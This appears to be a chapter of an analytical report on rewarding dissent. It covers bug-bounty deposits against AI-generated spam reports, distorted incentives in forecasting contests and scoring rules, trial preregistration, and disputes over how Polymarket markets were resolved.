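A person who runs a chatbot over the code and sends 100 reports, each with a 1% chance of being right, would expect to win $1,220 and lose $2,475 in deposits. Without the deposit, the same reports would bring in an expected $1,220 for almost no effort. A report with a 15% chance of being right would still have an expected gain of about $162, so the deposit wouldn't deter a serious researcher who could afford it.

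But it wouldn't have restored curl's old confirmation rate. Just under 5% of reports were genuine in 2025, so a typical report would still have been worth sending. To make reports with less than a 15% chance of being confirmed unprofitable, curl would have needed a deposit of about $215.

The right deposit also depends on the size of the prize:

| Award for a confirmed flaw | Break-even chance with a $25 deposit | Deposit needed for a 15% break-even chance |
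|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4.8% | $88 |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | $441 |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | $882 |

A flat fee therefore does least to discourage the boldest claims, because they carry the largest prizes. A fee high enough to deter long-shot reports of minor flaws may not deter long-shot reports of disastrous ones. That may be acceptable, since disastrous flaws are worth more checking, but it means a $25 deposit on a platform with large awards mainly keeps out spam.

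Stenberg considered charging reporters a fee but decided that dropping the bounty was better. Handling payments from many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed charges create more work for the people the fee is supposed to protect. A fee would also keep out some reporters with genuine findings. He had earlier called charging a hostile step for a project that tries to be as open as possible, though he didn't rule it out for the future.

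Deposits also create a conflict of interest. On Code4rena, the company whose software is at fault normally judges the report, and it avoids paying the bounty if it rejects the claim. Reporters can appeal to other judges, which gives them some protection but requires even more reviewers.

A deposit makes much less sense once a project has stopped paying for reports, as curl has. If $R$ is zero, a reporter can at best get their own money back, so any doubt about the report gives them an expected loss. The deposit would then drive away volunteers who report flaws out of goodwill, as well as careless reporters.

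### Cheaper checking

Projects can also try to reduce the work that each wrong report creates. Stenberg says that proposed changes to curl's code cause far less trouble than security reports, because about 200 automated checks run on each change before a person needs to look at it. Google's Patch Rewards Program has a similar advantage, since a reviewer can test a fix more easily than an argument that something is dangerous.

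Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so anyone can now see and help assess most claims, including those that fail. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers a little more time to use a flaw before the fix is released, and he doesn't expect it to reduce the total work per report.

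Demanding a reproducer used to make careless reporting hard, because building one took skill and time. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. A reproducer still saves reviewers from checking whether the bug exists, but they have to work out whether it is a vulnerability, and 36 of the 45 reports from OSS-Scanner were wrong about that.

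## Forecasting contests and payments for correcting a consensus

Forecasting contests avoid most of the checking that wore out curl's security team, because everyone answers the same questions with probabilities. Once the outcomes are known, a computer can score thousands of answers, usually with a proper rule such as the Brier score. But most contests give the prize to whoever has the best total score, which can make a gamble worthwhile even under a proper rule, as with MacKay's third-placed football forecaster.

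### Exaggerating to win

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, here called Ana and Ben. Ana thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening. Ben thinks 90%, and Ana expects him to say so. If she says 80%, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, so she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 91%, she beats him if it does happen, which raises her chance of winning to 80% but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.172.

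Ben can work this out too and say 92%. If both keep raising their answers, they end up at 100% and share the prize. Neither gains by giving a lower number, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. An observer learns only that both think the event is more likely than not.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about their score but also want to beat a rival. In the model, such forecasters typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Even a small bonus for winning can cause this. Suppose Ana loses $100 for each point of Brier score. Saying 91% costs her $1.21 on average and raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points, so it is worth doing if the bonus is more than about $2.

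Lichtendahl and Winkler add that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A reader who knows how much each forecaster exaggerates can correct for it, but that requires knowing how much each one wants to win.

At least one contest winner has described doing this deliberately. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest to predict games in the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle about modeling both the games and competitors' likely submissions. Landgraf then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this also wastes effort, because forecasters study their rivals instead of the events.

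Landgraf's account shows that a winner used the strategy, but not how many others did or how far it distorted their forecasts. Kaggle also let each contestant enter two models, so they could submit one honest model and gamble with the other.

### Leaders who hedge

Exaggeration makes a forecaster's total score less predictable, which helps a forecaster who needs luck to win but hurts one who is far ahead. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show that the best forecaster may do better by moving towards everyone else's answers.

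Suppose a contest has 12 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and one forecaster knows which answer to each has a 90% chance of being right. The others know nothing and say 50% every time, which gives them a Brier score of 0.25 per question (lower is better). If the informed forecaster says 90%, each likely outcome adds 0.01 to their total and each unlikely one adds 0.81, so they still win with up to three unlikely outcomes. If they say 70%, the outcomes add 0.09 and 0.49, and they still win with up to four. Saying 70% instead of 90% raises their chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%, but worsens their expected Brier score per question from 0.09 to 0.13.

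Monroe and colleagues prove that a leader like this one can gain by hedging however many questions a contest has, though many people in the field had assumed that honesty would become the best policy once there were enough. The gain becomes tiny as the number of questions grows. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster in the example already wins more than 99.9% of the time. But if only winning counts, even a tiny gain is a reason to hedge, and readers who trust the best forecaster will see 70% where they should see 90%. MacKay's switch to cautious probabilities while leading the departmental football tournament fits this pattern.

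Monroe and colleagues also show that two closely matched forecasters will report roughly what they believe if each is unsure enough about the other's answers. Each extra point of score then adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the contest works almost like a payment per point. With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, and the researchers expect exaggeration to become worthwhile again. They suggest revealing less of the leaderboard, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or far behind.

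They also conjecture that the best forecaster will still usually win a long contest, even if the forecasts are dishonest. That might be enough for an employer choosing whom to hire, but a government that wants to know the chance of a war needs the forecasts themselves to be honest.

### How small contests reward luck

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated how much contestants could gain by distorting their answers. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true odds competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. When answering honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting a single answer helped much less once a contest had about ten questions.

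Another simulation used ten yes-or-no questions and 35 forecasters. Skilled forecasters who took the question where their estimate was closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0 or 100% were the most successful at reaching the top five. Lucky unskilled forecasters came next, ahead of skilled forecasters who answered honestly. These results depend on the mix of players that Sempere and Lawsen chose, but they show that a short contest can favour contrarian long shots even when it scores every answer with a proper scoring rule.

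Delay can have a similar effect, because a penalty that arrives years later may hardly matter to the forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% of CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site then run from Georgetown University, on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under competition law by January 2025. The forecaster expected to gain a lot of points if it did. If it didn't, the question would stay open for years, and the forecaster probably wouldn't care about the score by the time it closed.

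Ranking forecasters against each other also discourages them from explaining their dissent, because a good argument helps their rivals. One top-ten forecaster on Metaculus, another forecasting site, admitted to commenting less for this reason, especially when there was prize money. An organisation that wants to correct a mistaken consensus needs dissenters' arguments as well as their forecasts.

### A proper score that stopped being proper

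Sempere and Lawsen found a separate problem in how Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Tetlock's tournament research, scores questions that close early. The site calculates a Brier score for each day a forecast stands and averages the results. It then subtracts the crowd's score and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster took part. Subtracting the crowd's score does no harm, because a forecaster can't change it.

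Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question closes with a "no" after a year. A forecaster says $q$ for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's whole record. If it doesn't, they make up only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score, where lower is better, is therefore

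$$0.1(1-q)^2 + 0.9\times\frac{2}{52}\,q^2,$$

which is lowest when

$$q=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 2/52}\approx 74\%.$$

So someone who believes 10% should say 74%. The first two weeks count 26 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, which distorts the best report in the same way as scoring economists only in crash years. The distortion can be even larger. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and none after that, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 where it needs 0.01.)

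The solution is to keep counting until the planned closing date and give everyone a score of zero for the days after an early close. The first two weeks then make up 2/52 of the total whenever the question closes, and the best report is 10%.

It is unclear how much this flaw affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probability started out too high, which is what the flaw would cause, though they don't think the forecasters inflated it on purpose. One question is weak evidence, since a crowd can overestimate a risk for many other reasons.

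Good Judgment, the company behind the site, said it already knew about the problem. It said it had raised the issue during the original tournament with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency running the contest, but other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its private platform for "Superforecasters", its title for its best forecasters, used a proper scoring rule.

### What the platforms have changed since 2021

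Good Judgment Open doesn't appear to have fixed its public rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, describes the same calculation and doesn't mention zero scores after an early close. It does list good comments and collegiality among the requirements for becoming a Superforecaster, which gives ambitious forecasters some reason to share their arguments.

CSET-Foretell passed to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND, which has since closed it. RAND's archive of the site's 298 scored questions still ranks forecasters by their score relative to the crowd. In its last years, the site let forecasters quit a question and receive no score for the remaining days, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Forecasters could therefore limit the damage from a forecast that was going badly. Good Judgment Open prohibits withdrawals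 to prevent this.

Metaculus already handled early closes correctly in 2021. Its *Scores FAQ* explains the zero scores using a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Without them, forecasters could benefit from predicting nearly 100% at first, when only a "yes" could close the question, and lowering their prediction later.

However, Metaculus changed how it divides prize money in March 2024. It now adds up each forecaster's "peer scores", which compare their logarithmic scores with everyone else's, and squares the total. Prizes are proportional to the squares, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. *New Tournament Scoring*, a Metaculus post by Sylvain, applied the old and new rules to past tournaments. The best forecaster's average share fell from 41% under the old rules to 21% under the new ones, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to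 73%.

Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example of a tournament with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize. An excellent forecaster averages 40 points a question, an equally good one joins halfway through, and a third averages 10. Two others have negative scores. The first three total 1,200, 600 and 300 points, so they receive about $762, $190 and $48.

Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That seems accurate for the leaders but less so for forecasters near zero. Consider a gamble that is equally likely to add or subtract 100 points. For someone with 1,200 points, the gamble raises the expected squared score by only 0.7%, so it stops being worthwhile if it also lowers the expected score by more than about four points. Someone with no points wins nothing without the gamble and has an even chance of a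 small prize with it. The rule therefore still encourages the weakest forecasters to take risks, because they have no prize to lose.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance of winning. Let $R_i$ be forecaster $i$'s score on an event, using 1 minus the Brier score so that higher is better. The event carries one point, and each of the $n$ forecasters wins it with probability

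$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right).$$

For each event, each of the $n$ forecasters starts with an equal chance, $1/n$, of winning a point. The rule then raises or lowers that chance according to how far the forecaster's score is above or below the average of the others. These adjustments cancel out, so the chances add up to one, and none can be negative because every score lies between 0 and 1. The organiser draws a winner for each event, and whoever collects the most points gets the prize.

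For a single event, a forecaster controls only $R_i$, because the rest of the formula depends on the outcome and other people's answers. The chance of winning therefore rises in a straight line with a proper score, and forecasters maximize it by reporting their real beliefs. In the earlier example, Ana has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.9% chance if she says 91%. This result depends on subtracting the others' scores. If the organiser divided each score by the total instead, the divisor would change with the outcome and forecasters would again misstate their beliefs.

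The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it to set payments between forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues turned those payments into chances of winning a single prize.

With several events, honesty also requires that learning how one event turned out, or what others said about it, doesn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the remaining events. Ten questions that all depend on the same election would violate this condition. A point matters only if it decides who comes first. When events are linked, one outcome may make a close finish more likely than the other, which gives the forecaster a reason to focus on that outcome, just as an economist scored only in crash years has a reason to focus on crashes.

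Organisers who can't rule out such links between events can pick one event at random and give the whole prize to the winner of its draw. This keeps everyone honest, but with $n$ forecasters, none ever has more than a $2/n$ chance of winning. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster facing 99 hopeless ones would win at most 2% of the time. Organisers could instead accept nearly honest answers. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) defines a standard that requires every report a strategic forecaster would sensibly give to be close to their belief on every event.

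When events are independent, the lottery that awards one point per event almost always picks the best forecaster if there are enough events, but it may need thousands. Suppose 100 events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% every time while the other says 65%. If both report honestly, the first has the better Brier total about 97% of the time. In the lottery, the first has only a 51% chance of winning each point and about a 59% chance of winning the most points. Raising that 59% to 95% would take more than 5,000 events.

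The lottery also works only with scores that have an upper and lower limit, which rules out the logarithmic score. It is better for getting honest probabilities than for identifying the best forecaster from a few dozen questions.

### Paying for the correction itself

Contests reward people for beating other forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule, which pays forecasters for improving on the consensus. Each forecaster sees the current consensus probability and can replace it with a different one. When the outcome is known, the forecaster receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one.

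With the logarithmic score, someone who changes the consensus from $c$ to $r$ receives

$$\ln\frac{r}{c}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{1-r}{1-c}\ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

Suppose the consensus is 5% and a dissenter reports 30%. The dissenter gains $\ln 6 = 1.79$ if the event happens and loses 0.31 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes 30% expects

$$0.3\times 1.79-0.7\times 0.31\approx +0.32.$$

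A bluffer who privately agrees with the consensus but reports 30% anyway expects

$$0.05\times 1.79-0.95\times 0.31\approx -0.20.$$

The dissenter expects to gain by speaking up, even though they think they are probably wrong. They claimed only a 30% chance of being right, so the penalty for being wrong is smaller than the reward for being right. The penalty grows if they claim a higher chance. If it were fixed and equal to the reward, anyone who put their chance of being right below 50% would expect to lose by speaking up.

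The honest dissenter's expected payment has a name in information theory. For a belief $p$ and a consensus $c$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,c)=p\ln\frac{p}{c}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c},$$

the relative entropy between the two. It is zero if the forecaster agrees with the consensus and positive otherwise, and it grows as they move further apart. Someone who believes $p$ but reports $r$ expects

$$D(p\,\|\,c)-D(p\,\|\,r).$$

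The first term is the average gain from disagreeing honestly, and the second is the average loss from misreporting. For the bluffer, the first term is zero, leaving only the loss of 0.20. Someone who believes the probability is 20% would still gain about 0.11 on average by reporting 30%, but would gain 0.14 by reporting 20%.

This rule also penalizes the scattershot agent, which makes 100 claims that each have a 3% chance of being right. Suppose the consensus probability for each claim is 3%, and the agent raises it to 50%. On average, the agent gains about 8 points in total from three correct claims and loses about 64 from the other 97. Repeating the consensus earns nothing, so an agent has to know something new to expect to gain points.

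The sponsor's costs are limited as well. If a second forecaster moves the probability from 30% to 20%, their payment depends on the change from 30%, not from the original 5%. When all the payments are added up, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the change from the first probability to the last. Starting from 5%, this can't exceed $\ln 20$, or about 3 points, however many people take part.

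### Collecting losses and fixing the baseline

The scheme deters bluffing only if losses are collected. Without them, it again rewards only vindicated dissent. If the loss of 0.31 were waived, the bluffer would expect to gain 0.09 instead of losing 0.20. The bluffer would do better still by reporting 100%, which would earn about 3 points if the event happened and lose nothing if it didn't.

A market can solve this by making people pay in advance. Changing the probability from 5% to 30% is equivalent to buying 2.10 shares for 0.31 in total, with each share paying 1 if the event happens, and the buyer can lose no more than that 0.31. More extreme reports can lose much more, because the logarithmic score has no lower limit. Someone who raises the consensus from 5% to 99.9% could lose almost 7 points, and a report of 100% risks an infinite loss. Metaculus limits answers on yes-or-no questions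 to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which also limits the losses. Like deposits for bug reports, requiring payment in advance keeps out people who have good information but little money.

The sponsor also has to record the consensus before the dissenter speaks, because people who predicted something surprising have an incentive to remember the majority as more mistaken than it was. If the consensus was 20%, a dissenter who raises it to 30% earns 0.41 when the event happens. If the dissenter can later persuade everyone that the consensus had been 5%, the payment rises to 1.79.

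Forecasters can sometimes manipulate even a recorded consensus. Sempere and Lawsen warn that a forecaster could make bad forecasts from many fake accounts to improve their own score relative to the crowd. Under Hanson's rule, an accomplice could push the consensus from 5% down to 1% so that the dissenter would earn more for raising it to 30%. But their two payments would add up to exactly what the dissenter would have received for moving it from 5% to 30% directly, so the pair gains nothing if both have to pay their losses. If accounts are free and no money is at stake, the accomplice can abandon the account and avoid the loss.

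The calculation also assumes that each forecaster reports once. A forecaster who can report again might first push the probability the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting them. This is risky, since others may correct the false report first, but the scoring rule alone doesn't prevent it.

Fame can outweigh all these payments. The bluffer expects to lose 0.20 by reporting 30%, but has a 5% chance of becoming known for predicting the event. If that reputation is worth more than about 4 points, a little over twice the payment for being right, bluffing becomes worthwhile. Sempere and Lawsen raise the same objection to lotteries, because forecasters may care more about being ranked first than about the prize. Forecasters can also enter many contests and publicize only their best results. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but organizers might then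 have to offer more money to make up for the lost prestige.

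## Claims fixed in advance: registered trials and disputed market wording

Like forecasters who publicize only their best contest, scientists can pick out the best result from a single study. Suppose a researcher testing a heart drug measures deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and artery width. If only blood pressure improves, the researcher could present lowering it as the drug's purpose and leave the other five results out of the paper.

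Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than 5% of the time. Half of those flukes would favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one outcome. With 20 independent outcomes, its chance of seeming to help on at least one is

$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 40\%.$$

Outcomes in the same patients tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure, but researchers can raise it by also choosing among age groups, doses and follow-up periods.

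Researchers can also look at the results first and then write a hypothesis to fit them, which is called HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). The analyst who predicted "serious instability" did something similar by deciding what the phrase meant after the year was over. "This drug is good for the heart" can mean at least as many things as the study measures. Researchers can HARK without being dishonest, because once they see the blood pressure result, they can easily believe that blood pressure was the point all along.

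Journals tend to favour positive results, whether or not those results contradict a consensus. Research on this bias can therefore show what happens when people get credit for hits and can hide misses, but not how they would respond to a reward specifically for dissent.

### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Medical researchers try to prevent this by registering trials. They record the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, in a public database before the results are known. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated every result in the same way and compared trials published before 2000 with later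 ones.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their registered main outcome. That is almost the same rate as before 2000. Some of those benefits may be real, but useless drugs would produce about as many if each trial measured 26 independent outcomes, so the benefits are better treated as ideas to test in the next trial.

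One of the older trials shows how much the choice of follow-up period can matter. The Coronary Drug Project, published in 1975, found no significant reduction in deaths over its original follow-up. A later, unplanned follow-up showed a significant benefit from niacin, one of the drugs tested. Kaplan and Irvin used the original period and counted the trial as showing no effect.

They don't claim that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%. No earlier trial was registered before publication and every later one was, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. They were able to rule out some explanations:

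- Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective alternatives instead of placebos, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).
- Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, not fewer.
- Researchers might have left earlier failures unpublished, but the search turned up only ten unpublished trials. Even if all ten were early failures, the earlier success rate would still be about 43%.

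Later trials also tended to measure different outcomes, but this explains little of the drop in the success rate. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an indirect measure, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, compared with about 4 of the 25 later ones, and it is easier to lower blood pressure than to prevent deaths. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the success rate still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

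Better medical care is harder to rule out as a cause. If patients in both groups already get good treatment, a new drug has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could be part of the explanation. The NHLBI also became much more involved in designing and running trials, and may have chosen to test treatments whose value was in real doubt.

Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 registered trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their researchers can't have registered them there at the start. Kaplan and Irvin required only that they register before publication. Some trials may have had a primary outcome fixed in an internal plan from the start, but then the registry wasn't what stopped the researchers from changing it.

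The before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that registration works. The 12 trials that found a benefit on another outcome are better evidence of the problem, because they show how many more successes researchers could have reported from the same data.

### Papers accepted before the results are in

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report, in which, before the results are known, the journal reviews the study and decides whether to publish it. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

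The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If a field's studies have 80% power, only 80% of them should succeed even if every hypothesis is true. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that power in psychology is notoriously low, which doesn't fit such a high success rate. The 44% is much easier to believe. Studies with 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms would produce it if about 52% of the hypotheses were true.

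Scheel and colleagues think one plausible cause of the gap is that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. The gap may also arise because researchers use the format to test different kinds of hypotheses. An early article on the format, *Registered Reports*, recommended it partly because researchers otherwise have little incentive to repeat earlier studies or report negative results. Someone who doubts a famous finding may therefore be more likely to test it in a registered report, and such tests should produce negative results more often than tests of a researcher's own favourite idea.

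Registered reports also commit both the researcher to a hypothesis and the journal to publishing whatever the result. The journal's commitment removes the reward for being right, so the researcher has much less to gain by hiding a failed prediction. Preregistration, in which researchers record a plan but usually get no such promise from a journal, seems to go with a smaller difference in the share of positive results. In one sample of psychology papers, 64% of the preregistered ones had positive results, compared with 79% of the others, and the preregistered group included some registered reports.

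Researchers can also record one plan and report another. About 70% of papers from psychology experiments with full questionnaires on file in a study registry left out at least one outcome, and about 40% did not fully report the experimental conditions. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* describes similar responses to disappointing trials, including not publishing them and searching for a subgroup in which the treatment seemed to work. A registry makes it possible to catch these discrepancies, but only if someone compares the paper with the record.

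### Questions a clairvoyant could answer

A trial's primary outcome is usually a measurement, such as the number of deaths within five years. Claims about politics or technology are harder to write in a form that will settle later arguments. Forecasters check the wording with the clairvoyance test. A claim passes if someone who could see the future perfectly, but couldn't ask what the forecaster meant, could say whether it comes true.

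"The AI boom in business will turn out to be hype" fails. The clairvoyant might see companies using AI every day, the shares of AI firms falling by half and productivity growing slightly faster than before, and still not know whether to answer yes or no. A contrarian could write a claim that passes by specifying five things:

| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Event | The share of US businesses that report using AI falls |
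| Threshold | By at least a quarter of its earlier level (from 20% to 15%, for example) |
| Date | Between the last survey period of 2026 and the last survey period of 2028 |
| Source | The national estimate in the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as first published, up to 31 March 2029 |
| Unclear cases | If the bureau ends the survey, or changes its AI question and publishes no comparable figure, the claim is void and nobody gets a score |

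The clairvoyant now only has to look up two numbers to settle the claim. The contrarian can add a probability, such as 10%, and someone can record everyone else's estimate.

The last row is the easiest to forget. Without it, the contrarian could accept a low figure if it supported the claim, but blame it on a question's new wording if it didn't.

### Was it a suit?

Users of Polymarket, a large prediction market, have bet on wording that fails the test. They trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In 2025 they could bet on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had usually worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion, but in late June he appeared in a jacket, collared shirt and matching trousers.

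The rules left the decision to a consensus of credible reporting. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, but traders disputed the result. Polymarket sends such disputes to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on the answer. They chose "no" with 93.25% of the vote, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Trading had reached $242 million by then, but less money depended on the final ruling because that total counts a share every time it changes hands.

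People who had bet "yes" objected that the BBC and Reuters had called the outfit a suit, The Defiant reported. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, told DL News that under the rules, voters had to judge "if the media believes it is a suit", not whether they thought so themselves. But Polymarket said on 1 July that credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

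The voters had already ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Traders seem to have expected them to be consistent, because "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stage. By then the price was mainly a forecast of the vote, so someone certain that Zelensky had worn a suit could still have agreed with a price of 20 cents.

Even a clairvoyant who had seen every photograph of Zelensky could not have settled the bet without knowing what counted as a suit and how many news outlets made a consensus. The market's creators could have avoided both problems by asking whether Reuters would describe his clothing as a suit in an article published before 1 July.

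### Was it an invasion?

On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Polymarket already had a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. Its rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, required a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" and again relied on a consensus of credible sources.

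Polymarket ruled that the U.S. raid in Venezuela didn't qualify as an invasion. President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, but the company said this was not enough to turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. By then, traders had wagered more than $10.5 million, according to Quartz. The price of a "yes" fell below 5 cents after the ruling, and the January contract later resolved to "no".

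One trader complained that Polymarket was redefining words at will, and that sending in troops to seize a head of state was obviously an invasion. The trader had a good case in everyday English, but the market's written rules were narrower than its title. A raid that ends with the troops flying home doesn't clearly establish control over territory.

The word "intended" was a more serious flaw. A clairvoyant could watch every soldier enter and leave Venezuela without knowing what the US government meant to achieve. If the market had asked whether US troops would hold any Venezuelan town for at least 72 hours, nobody would have needed to judge Trump's intentions.

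### Newer disputes over more careful wording

Two disputes in June 2026 show that a market can go wrong even when its question looks precise. In one market, people bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, but didn't announce it until 1 June. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), Polymarket then added a note that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". UMA's voters settled on "no", with 98.6% of the voting power in favour.

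Strategy did sell by 31 May, and the market's question was clear, but the original rules apparently gave no date by which the evidence had to appear. Polymarket added that deadline after people had placed their bets, and one trader claimed to have lost $500,000 as a result. An earlier market, on whether the Trump administration would send Congress a report on military action in Venezuela, had better rules for this. The rules, listed by Struct, used the date on the report and allowed up to ten more days for it to be published.

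The other dispute involved far more money. Polymarket's users had traded about $479 million on when the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal", including $177 million on a deadline of 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the rules accepted an agreement stating that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease" but excluded temporary agreements.

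The two countries then announced a memorandum that fitted both descriptions. It declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but it also gave the countries 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Trump signed it on 17 June, after the deadline, and told reporters the same day that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". UMA's voters still decided that the countries had reached a permanent deal by the deadline. In Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, losing bettors also object that the US government never officially confirmed a signed agreement in time.

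The market's rules defined the difficult word and listed an exclusion, but didn't specify which applied if an agreement met both. Even with better drafting, nobody could confirm by 15 June that a peace would be permanent, so the market had to be settled on the text of the deal. Ynetnews reported that the two sides had attacked each other again within weeks, but a dissenter who had said that no lasting peace was coming would still have lost the bet.

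Naming a single source avoids arguments about consensus, but makes the claim depend on that source. In early December 2026, Polymarket had another unsettled dispute over whether anyone would move bitcoin belonging to its unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. The market's rules rely on the wallets that Arkham, a data company, labels as Satoshi's, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. A bettor could be right about whether Satoshi's bitcoin would move and still lose because Arkham had mislabelled a wallet.

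These cases show that somebody has to apply the written criteria, and that this person's incentives matter. They aren't evidence of how often such criteria fail, because newspapers rarely report on a market that settles without an argument.

### Judges who lose money by dissenting

UMA's voting system is almost the opposite of a vindication reward. Voters commit tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some of them to the winners. Suppose a voter gains $g$ for being in the majority, loses $l$ for being in the minority, and thinks "yes" will win with probability $m$. Voting "yes" is worth $mg-(1-m)l$ and voting "no" is worth $(1-m)g-ml$, so "yes" is better whenever $m$ is above one half, whatever the voter believes is true. Someone who is 95% sure that Zelensky wore a suit, but gives "yes" only a 10% chance of winning the vote, has a higher expected payoff from voting "no".

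The system works if voters expect each other to vote for the truth. Polymarket told Barron's (2026) that the penalties discourage incorrect votes. But the official answer is whatever the majority chooses, so a dissenting voter can never be vindicated. This may be why majorities reach 93%, 98.6% and more than 99% on bitterly disputed questions, so near-unanimity under these rules isn't good evidence that the answer was clear.

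Large token holders can also decide the outcome by themselves. In the Iran vote, seven of the 565 participants held 50.3% of the votes, and all seven chose "yes". That figure comes from Omer Aganihu, a bettor who lost about $2,300 on the ruling and so had a reason to look for problems. According to The Defiant, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation similarly found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

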